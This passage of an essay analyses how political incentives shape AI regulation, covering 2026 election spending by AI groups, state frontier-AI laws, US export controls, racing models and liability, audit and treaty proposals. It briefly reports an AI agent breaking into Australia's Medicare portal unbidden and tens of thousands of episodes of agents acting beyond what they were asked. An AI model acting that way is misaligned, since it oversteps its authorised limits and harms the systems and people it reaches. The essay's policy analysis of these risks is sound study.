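| Florida 25th District | Public First | Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | Marques (Republican) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | Rutinel (Democrat) | $600,000 | Won |
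| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Won |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than AI money does. The Democrat won every race in the table except Nebraska's, where the main challenger was an independent. In Florida, Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one but lost because it had backed the Republican in a very good year for Democrats.

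South Carolina's Senate race is the best evidence of a backlash against AI groups' election spending. Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won a seat that Republicans had held for decades. But Democrats also took Senate seats in Kansas and Iowa, where AI groups had spent much less, so the nickname may not have decided the race.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. Whether this suggests that those records hurt them depends on how common such records were among Republicans in close seats. If 80% had them, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to have them even if the records had no effect on the results.

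The networks' high win rates are just as misleading. After the summer primaries, CNBC counted 25 wins among the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future whose primaries were over. If each already had a 95% chance of winning, about 25 would have won without the money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same problem in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI networks modelled themselves. Fairshake claimed winners in 86 of its 93 races. It had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

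A network has a reason to back candidates who are already likely to win, since a grateful member of Congress may be useful later. Donors also avoid races they expect to lose. Wins and losses therefore can't show how much influence the money bought. To measure that, one would need to compare the votes on AI bills of members who received help with those of similar members who received none.

Leading the Future didn't expect its own cause to win many votes. Before the Texas primary in March, its Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won the nomination. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). Such advertising can help elect an ally without persuading any voters that AI needs less regulation.

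### A worried majority with other priorities

The public mostly disagreed with Leading the Future. An Associated Press and NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the concern crossed party lines. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the same proportion for protecting workers. Only about half attached that much importance to promoting innovation.

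But AI ranked 29th of 39 issues when Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people, Rogelberg reports. Similarly, Americans told Gilens and colleagues that they wanted more disaster prevention, but they had never rewarded a president for it in Healy and Malhotra's data. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast may still base her vote on the cost of rent. Few people in the October poll thought either party would handle AI better, so even those who cared most had no obvious way to vote on it.

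Seven in ten Americans, however, opposed building a data centre in their own area, and on election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Ballot measures let people vote on data centres separately from other issues. People could also blame data centres for higher electricity bills and trouble getting water. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, nearly twice as much as all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

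The majority won here because the cost was local and visible, and because a political party thought the issue would win votes and paid to publicise it. Wilson would have called this entrepreneurial politics. The win is only weak evidence about whether voters would reward a politician for lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe, which doesn't show up on their electricity bills. Stopping a data centre in one county also doesn't necessarily make AI safer, since the company can build it in another.

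Organised companies had more success outside elections. On 29 September 2026 the White House and leading technology companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites reporting that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the accord. The government accepted the companies' promises of safeguards, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord created no regulator, although most of the public wanted the government to keep AI under control.

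Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors had already earned clear returns on their donations around Trump's inauguration. The accord and Brockman's $25 million donation in 2025 to a super PAC aligned with Trump both fit that argument. However, Trump also opposed slowing AI down because he feared that China would get ahead, and he might have done so without any donations. The industry was also divided. By the autumn, leaders of some of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

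### Duties delayed, weakened and passed anyway

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies whose AI helps make "high-risk" decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. The main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force that delayed them to December 2027 and delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause.

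The incentive explanation predicts this delay, but the European Commission had another reason for it. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready, which made the rules hard to follow. Another delay after the standards are published would point to lobbying, because that reason would no longer apply.

The same amendment banned apps that use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, effective December 2026. The makers of such apps have few political allies, and their victims can describe what happened to them. Lawmakers thus gave established companies at least another year and disreputable ones about four months. The contrast supports the incentive explanation, although a ban is also much simpler to apply than a set of technical duties. But the Act's duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the ones closest to catastrophic risk,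 had already started in August 2025, which counts against that explanation.

In the United States, the industry tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1, as The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) reports. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also offered Congress federal rules on online safety in return for overriding state AI laws, but it had no deal by July 2026.

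The 99 to 1 vote was a striking defeat for an organised industry, though the margin exaggerates the opposition, since senators have little reason to stay on a side that has clearly lost. The industry's opponents were also organised. Governors, state legislators and attorneys general of both parties stood to lose power, and they could object without first collecting small donations from millions of citizens.

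Three large states then passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes what the laws contain, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois audits.

| State law | In effect | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
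| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These laws show that organised companies can't block everything they dislike, but two of the laws are weaker than what their sponsors first proposed. California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, saying it was too broad and might stifle innovation. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the governor negotiated the maximum down to $1 million before she signed it. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the smallest of them takes in $1 million in less than a day.

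The weakening is consistent with lobbying, but also with governors who thought the first drafts were badly designed. The Illinois law fits the lobbying explanation less well, because it came last and requires more than the earlier laws. But its audits don't start until 2028, so the companies have more than a year to seek changes.

These laws were easier to pass because the companies were divided, with Anthropic endorsing further California legislation after the veto. It also helped that the laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do, which costs them far less than a rule that could stop them from releasing a model. The laws cover only large developers, so they don't look like the attempt by big companies to keep out small ones that Stigler might have suspected.

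Three laws are also a small sample. State legislators introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025, and a fair test would require counting how many of the strict ones died without a vote. From what is known, organised companies could often delay a duty or make it cheaper to comply with, but they could not get rid of it. This supports a weaker form of Stigler's prediction, which he said held "as a rule".

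### Waiting for harm

Australia seems to have behaved as the incentive explanation predicts. In June 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) run by OpenAI broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that by November his government was planning tougher AI rules.

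The case fits the reasoning explanation equally well. Ministers learned from the breach that an AI agent could get into a government system without anyone ordering an attack, and they also faced an angry public. Their knowledge and their incentives improved at the same time, as they did for DuPont's managers and for South Korean officials after MERS. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether anyone had warned ministers of such a breach beforehand, and what the ministers did about it. The government was also the victim, so it had a direct interest in acting that it would not have had if the agent had broken into a private clinic.

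People worried about catastrophe can be encouraged that a minor harm was enough to prompt stricter rules. But a small accident can do that only if someone reports it, and the government didn't learn of this one for about three months.

The United States moved much earlier. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues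 that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The administration was friendly to the AI industry and opposed to slowing AI down, yet it imposed a heavier burden on one of the richest AI companies than anything in the state laws. This fits poorly with the prediction about organised companies. On its face, it also contradicts the prediction that governments wait for a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, because no such AI disaster had happened.

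National security officials face different incentives from a health minister asked to pay for a stockpile, because they expect blame if a foreign government gets a dangerous technology on their watch. Export controls also gave them a ready tool that required no new law and almost no money, and they could reverse the decision within three weeks. The cost fell on one company and its customers, and voters were not asked to pay for anything. Early action can therefore be the safe choice for an official's career, just as delay is for a drug regulator who fears a scandal more than deaths that go unseen.

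This reading is plausible, but it makes the incentive explanation harder to test. If one set of incentives can explain inaction and another can explain action, the theory fits any result. To be useful, it has to predict when governments will act early. A reasonable prediction is that they would do so when officials can blame a foreign rival, already have the legal power and don't have to ask voters for money. In that case, governments would restrict a dangerous AI model well before they paid for the wastewater monitoring in Shulman and Thornley's package, even if the monitoring would save more lives.

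The government may have been retaliating against Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in September a federal appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had also funded the network that opposed Leading the Future. The government compelled Anthropic but only made a request to OpenAI, whose president was a large donor to Trump's side. However, the fact that it approached OpenAI at all is evidence against retaliation as the only motive, and officials may have been more worried about Anthropic's models.

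Outsiders can't settle this, because by early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The test results would be the most useful evidence. If officials found a specific danger in Anthropic's two models and saw it fixed before 1 July, they had good information and some reason to act on it. If the models came back unchanged, the danger was probably not the only reason for withdrawing them.

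## What the incentive explanation implies for governing AI

If the American government used export controls partly to punish Anthropic, giving officials more power over AI could do harm as well as good. Tabarrok (2024), an economics blogger, had already argued more broadly in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments have such bad incentives that involving them could raise the risk from AI, even if AI is dangerous.

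### The case against asking governments for help

Tabarrok's argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after its present leaders have left office, so they have little reason to prevent it.
2. Governments compete with each other militarily, so they will keep building AI for war and surveillance whatever rules they write for private companies.
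3. Governments protect small, organised groups at everyone else's expense.
4. Regulation will therefore hold back useful AI while governments keep the most dangerous kinds for themselves.

For the second premise, he points out that governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while they raced each other to build nuclear weapons. For the third, he points to the Senate's early hearings on AI, where one senator asked about royalties for local news media and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman had been thinking of jobs.

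Tabarrok also expects campaigns for AI safety to backfire when they succeed. He treats the success of the American environmental movement of the 1970s as the most that such campaigners could hope for. That movement won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Tabarrok says the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and that the paperwork hurts a small clean-energy company far more than it hurts Shell. He expects the same of AI rules that require permits.

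Much of the evidence on elections and lobbying supports his first and third premises, but his conclusion doesn't follow from them. Governments will write rules for AI in any case, so even if their default policy is bad, a campaigner still has to ask whether one more proposal would make those rules better or worse.

The choice of environmental laws as an example is also selective. The Clean Air Act, the bans on leaded petrol and the ozone treaty did much of what campaigners wanted. One difference is that the National Environmental Policy Act prescribes a procedure, which a project's opponents can use to delay it in court, while a ban on leaded petrol prescribes a result. That is a reason to be careful about whether an AI law prescribes a procedure or a result.

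The military premise has a similar gap, because a government can restrict private AI and still build military AI, or do neither. But armed forces already rely on commercial models, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows, so a rule that slowed AI companies would probably slow military AI too.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Tabarrok that people who want AI regulation already know it often misfires, but think having none would be worse. He wants companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody can run a secret project, and to publish their reasons for thinking those systems safe, but he does not want more regulation in general. Richard Ngo, another commenter, replied that campaigners had written very little about how captured regulation might raise the risk. He thinks strict controls could themselves lead to catastrophe, either through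 a totalitarian government or because governments prove worse than companies at making AI safe.

Another reader asked why anyone would entrust humanity's survival to firms that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms handle the future better than politicians do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust his soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. Politicians lack this incentive because they have nothing to sell when they retire.

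A patient farmer protects his soil because he owns it, but an AI company's owners would bear only a small part of the damage from a disaster. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion. Releasing a new model has a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and does $100 trillion of damage to everyone else. The owners have an expected gain of $49.5 billion and an expected loss of $10 billion, so they release the model however patient they are, even though the expected loss to everyone else is $1 trillion.

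Tabarrok also wrote that no government would seriously consider regulating *misalignment*, in which an AI system acts on its own against human interests. Three American states have since passed laws on the most advanced models, though mild ones, so he was too pessimistic about that.

### How racing teams use information

Kokotajlo's proposal assumes that more openness makes AI safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which more openness makes AI less safe.

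Each team in their model has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of succeeding and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. A team counts its own success as 1 and a disaster as 0. It counts a rival's success as 1 minus its *enmity*, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

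Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55% of races instead of 50%, but a tenth of those wins would end in disaster. It would end up with a successful AI in 49.4% of races, slightly less than the 50% it would get with full safety.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Each does best by setting its safety at half its capability. If the rival does this, its score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of *s*, for example, then wins with probability 1.2 − *s*. Its chance of building a successful AI is (1.2 − *s*) × *s*, which is highest when *s* is 0.6. Less capable teams therefore take greater risks. On average, the chance of disaster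 is one in three.

If capabilities are public, a team with a capability of 1.2 may learn that its rival's is 0.8. The rival would drop every precaution to win, because at this level of enmity it has nothing to lose. That would give it a score of 0.8, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4 to stay ahead. The leader wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. Some races are less close, and the average chance across all of them is 42%.

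The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for this case and three others.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but companies can't forget what they know about their own models. The realistic choice is between the last two columns, and which of them is safer varies by row. When a small cut in safety gives a large advantage and enmity is moderate, as in the third row, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk. Lower enmity always makes this race safer.

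Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* why information can either reduce or increase competition between rivals. Rivals may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or harder if they discover that they are close.

*Racing to the Precipice* makes some strong assumptions. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do. All teams agree on how dangerous it is to cut safety. The model also assumes that nobody outside the race learns anything, so it leaves out voters, courts and regulators who could use the same information to make the teams act more safely.

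Some evidence suggests that news of a rival's progress speeds companies up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A safety warning can also reveal a company's progress to its rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders to patch their systems, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model capable of finding those weaknesses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

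In Ding's model, a laboratory decides whether to publish proof of a danger and a rival decides whether to speed up in response. The most advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the largest lead to lose. Paying laboratories to report brings in more warnings, but over a wide range it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Doubling a laboratory's total reward for reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one leads the rival to speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often.

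Laboratories can still reduce the overall risk by issuing warnings, even though a warning sometimes makes a rival speed up. Ding shows that this holds when a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, but it may not hold if the laboratory receives large payments from outside. Adding a confidential channel to a narrower audience makes each public warning less likely to prompt the rival to speed up. This suggests that a law on incident reports should require laboratories to tell defenders and regulators first and the public later, with a fixed publication date to prevent indefinite delay.

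### When rivals can watch each other

AI companies make decisions every month and can respond to one another, which changes the value of openness. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits for good.

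If the risk is low, the companies always race. If it is high, mutual restraint is stable and a permanent race is not. At intermediate risk, either pattern can occur, depending on what each company expects of the other. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

The companies count only their own lost profits, so they tolerate a great deal of danger. Suppose that racing raises both companies' profits by 10% a year, that safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Advancing in step with safety research then raises profits by 5% a year. The companies prefer this to racing only if racing carries at least a 5% risk of disaster a year, or about 39% over a decade. A society that also counted the deaths would stop racing at a far lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint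 would be easier to sustain if the companies bore some of society's losses, and liability would make them bear some.

They also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. A company that can develop a model in secret for months can build a large lead before its rival responds. This supports Kokotajlo's demand for public reports on internal systems, but the one-off race counts against it.

Both results can hold because a team in the single-race model learns how close its rival is, while a company in the repeated-race model learns whether its rival is keeping to a shared pace. An inspector could try to supply only the second kind of information by reporting whether each company has stayed under an agreed limit, without publishing how capable its systems are.

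Restraint also requires companies to believe in the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that too many companies don't want to slow down, don't believe in the risks and perhaps don't care about them. He rejected the idea that everyone in the industry wants to go slowly but feels forced to race. If he is right, part of the race comes from a mistaken belief, though one that makes the companies holding it a lot of money.

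Public statements since then suggest the opposite. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. That September, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that work on the risks could keep up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. But a chief executive gives up nothing by endorsing a slowdown that hasn't started. Critics also suspect that a government-run slowdown would protect the companies already in the lead.

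### Whose motives each measure depends on

Every proposal for controlling AI needs somebody to act, and we can compare proposals by asking what that person gains or loses.

| Measure | Who has to act | Why they would | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Injured people and judges | Compensation | The company can't pay, or nobody is left to sue |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | Fewer claims to pay | Their policies exclude the largest losses |
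| Outside audits | Auditors | Reputation | They want the company's business next year |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Conscience, or fear of the danger | Lost careers and lost shares |
| Licensing | Regulators | Blame after an accident | Lobbying, or too little expertise |
| International agreement | Rival governments | Fear of a shared disaster | Hope of winning |

Once a liability law is in force, it doesn't depend on ministers to enforce it, because injured people have their own reasons to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for harm from defective systems. But ordinary liability does little to prevent catastrophes. The trillion-dollar company in the earlier example would already lose everything in a disaster, so the threat of having to pay $100 trillion more would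 not change its owners' incentives.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for near misses instead. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that the same fault had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. Under a rule like Weil's, the company would pay the $10 million plus the expected value of the larger harm, which is $10 billion. It could afford that, and its owners would have a strong reason to avoid small accidents that might have been large ones. But the judge has to estimate the probability, and changing the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million would cut the extra payment to $10 million.

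Compulsory insurance gives an insurer a financial reason to want the developer to be careful, and the insurer can inspect the developer before anything goes wrong. However, no insurer could cover $100 trillion. American law requires nuclear plants to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but together these cover only about $16 billion per accident, and the law caps the industry's liability near that level. An insurer that sells more cover than it could ever pay out doesn't bear the worst losses, and neither do the shareholders. Insurance should therefore help most with medium-sized accidents, provided insurers can learn to price them.

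Legislators still have to pass such laws, and companies have strong reasons to resist them. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The results of an audit depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. The rating agencies that overrated mortgage bonds took their fees from the bonds' issuers. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on auditors of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For randomly chosen factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

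A legislature could copy this design for AI with little trouble, but it would need enough independent experts. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that AI companies are drawing away university professors and students whose expertise society needs to govern AI. An auditor who hopes to work for a company one day also has a reason to audit it leniently, whoever pays her now.

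Employees usually know about a danger before any auditor does, as TEPCO's tsunami specialists did. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would protect people who report a serious danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken the law. This would remove the fear of dismissal, but an employee would still lose money if her report halved the value of her shares. The report must also reach someone with a reason to act, since a warning to a regulator who has already decided to wait will achieve no more than the TEPCO specialists' memos did.

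Licensing is the only domestic measure in the table that lets someone stop a dangerous model before its release, and it depends most on officials. A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from releasing advanced AI systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 report for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel argues that licences would reduce competition, especially from small firms and developers who share their software freely. He prefers to start with lighter measures such as disclosure, and thinks companies often have strong financial reasons to fix problems they cause.

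That holds for a fault that drives customers away, but much less for harm to people who were never customers. Broughel's worry about competition is more serious. In *Racing to the Precipice*, however, fewer teams usually means less danger, so a licence that shuts out small firms could both raise prices and lower the risk. Whether the lower risk justifies the higher prices depends on how large the risk is, and a licensing office would hear more about that from licensed firms than from anyone else.

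These weaknesses differ enough that one measure can make up for another's. A regulator who has received a candid audit finds it harder to claim ignorance later, and an insurer can require the audit even when the regulator doesn't.

### Agreements between rival governments

Economists disagree about whether governments that understood the danger would hold back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In this model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses therefore always loses ground, and every country chooses less safety than would be best for the world.

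But this formula has no term for disaster, so a country in the model could never hold back out of fear of one. Its pessimistic conclusion applies to governments that think only about relative power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the risk of disaster and finds that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people.

A simplified version shows how the answer depends on what a country loses by coming second. Suppose two evenly matched countries can both pause, which carries no risk of disaster and gives each a 50% chance of eventually coming out ahead. The leader gets 1 and the other gets 1 minus *W*, where *W* is the loss from coming second. A country that races while its rival pauses is certain to win unless it causes a disaster, which has a 15% chance of happening and is worth 0. Pausing is then worth 1 − *W*/2 on average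 and racing is worth 0.85, so a country breaks the pause only if *W* is above 0.3. A government should therefore keep the pause if it expects to lose a tenth of everything it values by coming second, but race if it expects to lose half.

*W* plays the same role here as enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. An agreement that promised the second-place country a share of the benefits would lower *W*. *The IAEA Solution* analyses such a deal, in which the trailing country agrees not to pursue one type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both countries gain from the deal, so they keep to it without enforcement. But when the rewards for being first are high, the deal works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries.

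A government's beliefs about the danger affect its choice as much as its rewards do. If it thinks racing carries a 2% chance of disaster instead of 15%, it breaks the pause whenever *W* is above 0.04. Evidence about the danger could therefore do more for a treaty, if both governments accept that evidence, than any change in how either elects its leaders.

### What AI tools could change

Governments may soon have cheap AI advisers that forecast well and read every report. Their effect will depend on who receives the advice, because even perfect advice will change little if officials already understand a risk and don't want to act on it. TEPCO's managers, for example, sent their engineers' estimate out for more study, and they could have done the same with an AI model's estimate.

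A minister can also choose which tool to consult and how to phrase the question, and if she wants reassurance, she may keep asking until she gets it. If a government takes advice on AI policy from a model built by an AI company, that company also profits more from some answers than others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that even very advanced AI could give us a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, people's incentives will still matter.

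The tools look more promising when outsiders use them. Court cases took years to reveal what TEPCO's engineers had calculated. A lawyer with an AI system could search a company's emails for such a calculation in days, which would make it cheaper to sue and riskier for a manager to ignore a warning. Once the recommendations from a pandemic exercise are public, a local journalist could use the same system to check every month which ones a ministry has carried out.

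Most voters would never read the result, but an opposition candidate would, and would have a strong reason to tell them about it. On the earlier figures for flood prevention, the average project would be worthwhile for a politician if voters credited her with only about 15% of the savings. A tool that led voters to give her that much credit would change her decision, although she would learn nothing new about floods from it.

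Rival governments could use similar tools to check that each is keeping to an agreement, perhaps with software that monitors how much computing power a data centre uses for training. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the tools for controlling the pace of AI do not yet exist. Both sides would also have to trust the software, so neither could simply supply its own.

People can more easily trust an AI system when they can check its work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with a clear right answer and how well it does on open-ended ones. Finding a broken promise in a pile of documents has a clear right answer, since a person can look up the page, while judging whether a country is ready for an unprecedented pandemic is open-ended. Governments should therefore expect AI to help more with checking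 what people did than with deciding what to do.

Lobbyists will have these tools too, and they can already afford good lawyers. Cheap analysis might help a small campaign group more than it helps Meta, but nobody has tested this.

### Slow reforms and fast technology

Karnofsky has given two reasons for not working on improving institutions in general. Very powerful AI may arrive before reform is complete, and it is hard to find a change that would improve all decisions. The effects of a new voting system, for example, are hard to predict as circumstances change. He would first work out which specific measures reduce the largest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help people judge those measures and act on them.

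Recent events lend some support to the first reason. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. Parekh writes that governments have mostly responded by debating, drafting and waiting. OpenAI, however, had paused training twice since July, so a company can sometimes stop faster than a government can force it to.

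A slow reform can reduce risk more than a quick one, even if it might come too late. Suppose one reform takes ten years and would then halve the risk from AI, while another takes one year and would cut it by a tenth. If there is a 40% chance that the dangerous period comes within ten years, the slow reform reduces the risk by 30% on average, and the quick one by less than 10%. The quick reform reduces the risk more only if the dangerous period is at least 80% likely to come before the slow reform is finished.

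Few forecasters are that sure. Toby Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, but that he can't rule out that it will arrive within nine months. He concludes that governments should prepare for it to arrive early while starting on institutions and treaties that may take many years.

The odds of passing a reform may matter more than its speed. A one-in-ten chance of becoming law would cut the slow reform's average effect from 30% to 3%. Karnofsky's second reason is stronger than his first. People can predict and test the effects of a narrow rule, such as random assignment of AI auditors, so it is easier to defend than a new electoral system.

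Kapoor and colleagues make the strongest case that there is time for reform. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations change more slowly than technology and will set the pace at which AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but patients will wait for them as long as clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to redesign the institutions that cause such delays, whereas some people cite the delays to dismiss AI and others ignore them. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they want to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

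This argument is convincing for hospitals, schools and law firms, where AI can do little until somebody adopts it. It is weaker for deliberate attacks and for accidents inside AI companies. A criminal with a capable model doesn't have to wait for a ministry to change its procedures, and neither did the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

Resilience is attractive partly because a country can build it whatever its rivals do. It can patch its software, store protective equipment and keep spare power supplies, and these measures help against ordinary accidents as well as AI. But they are also a form of prevention, so a politician who funds them still gets credit only if somebody notices.
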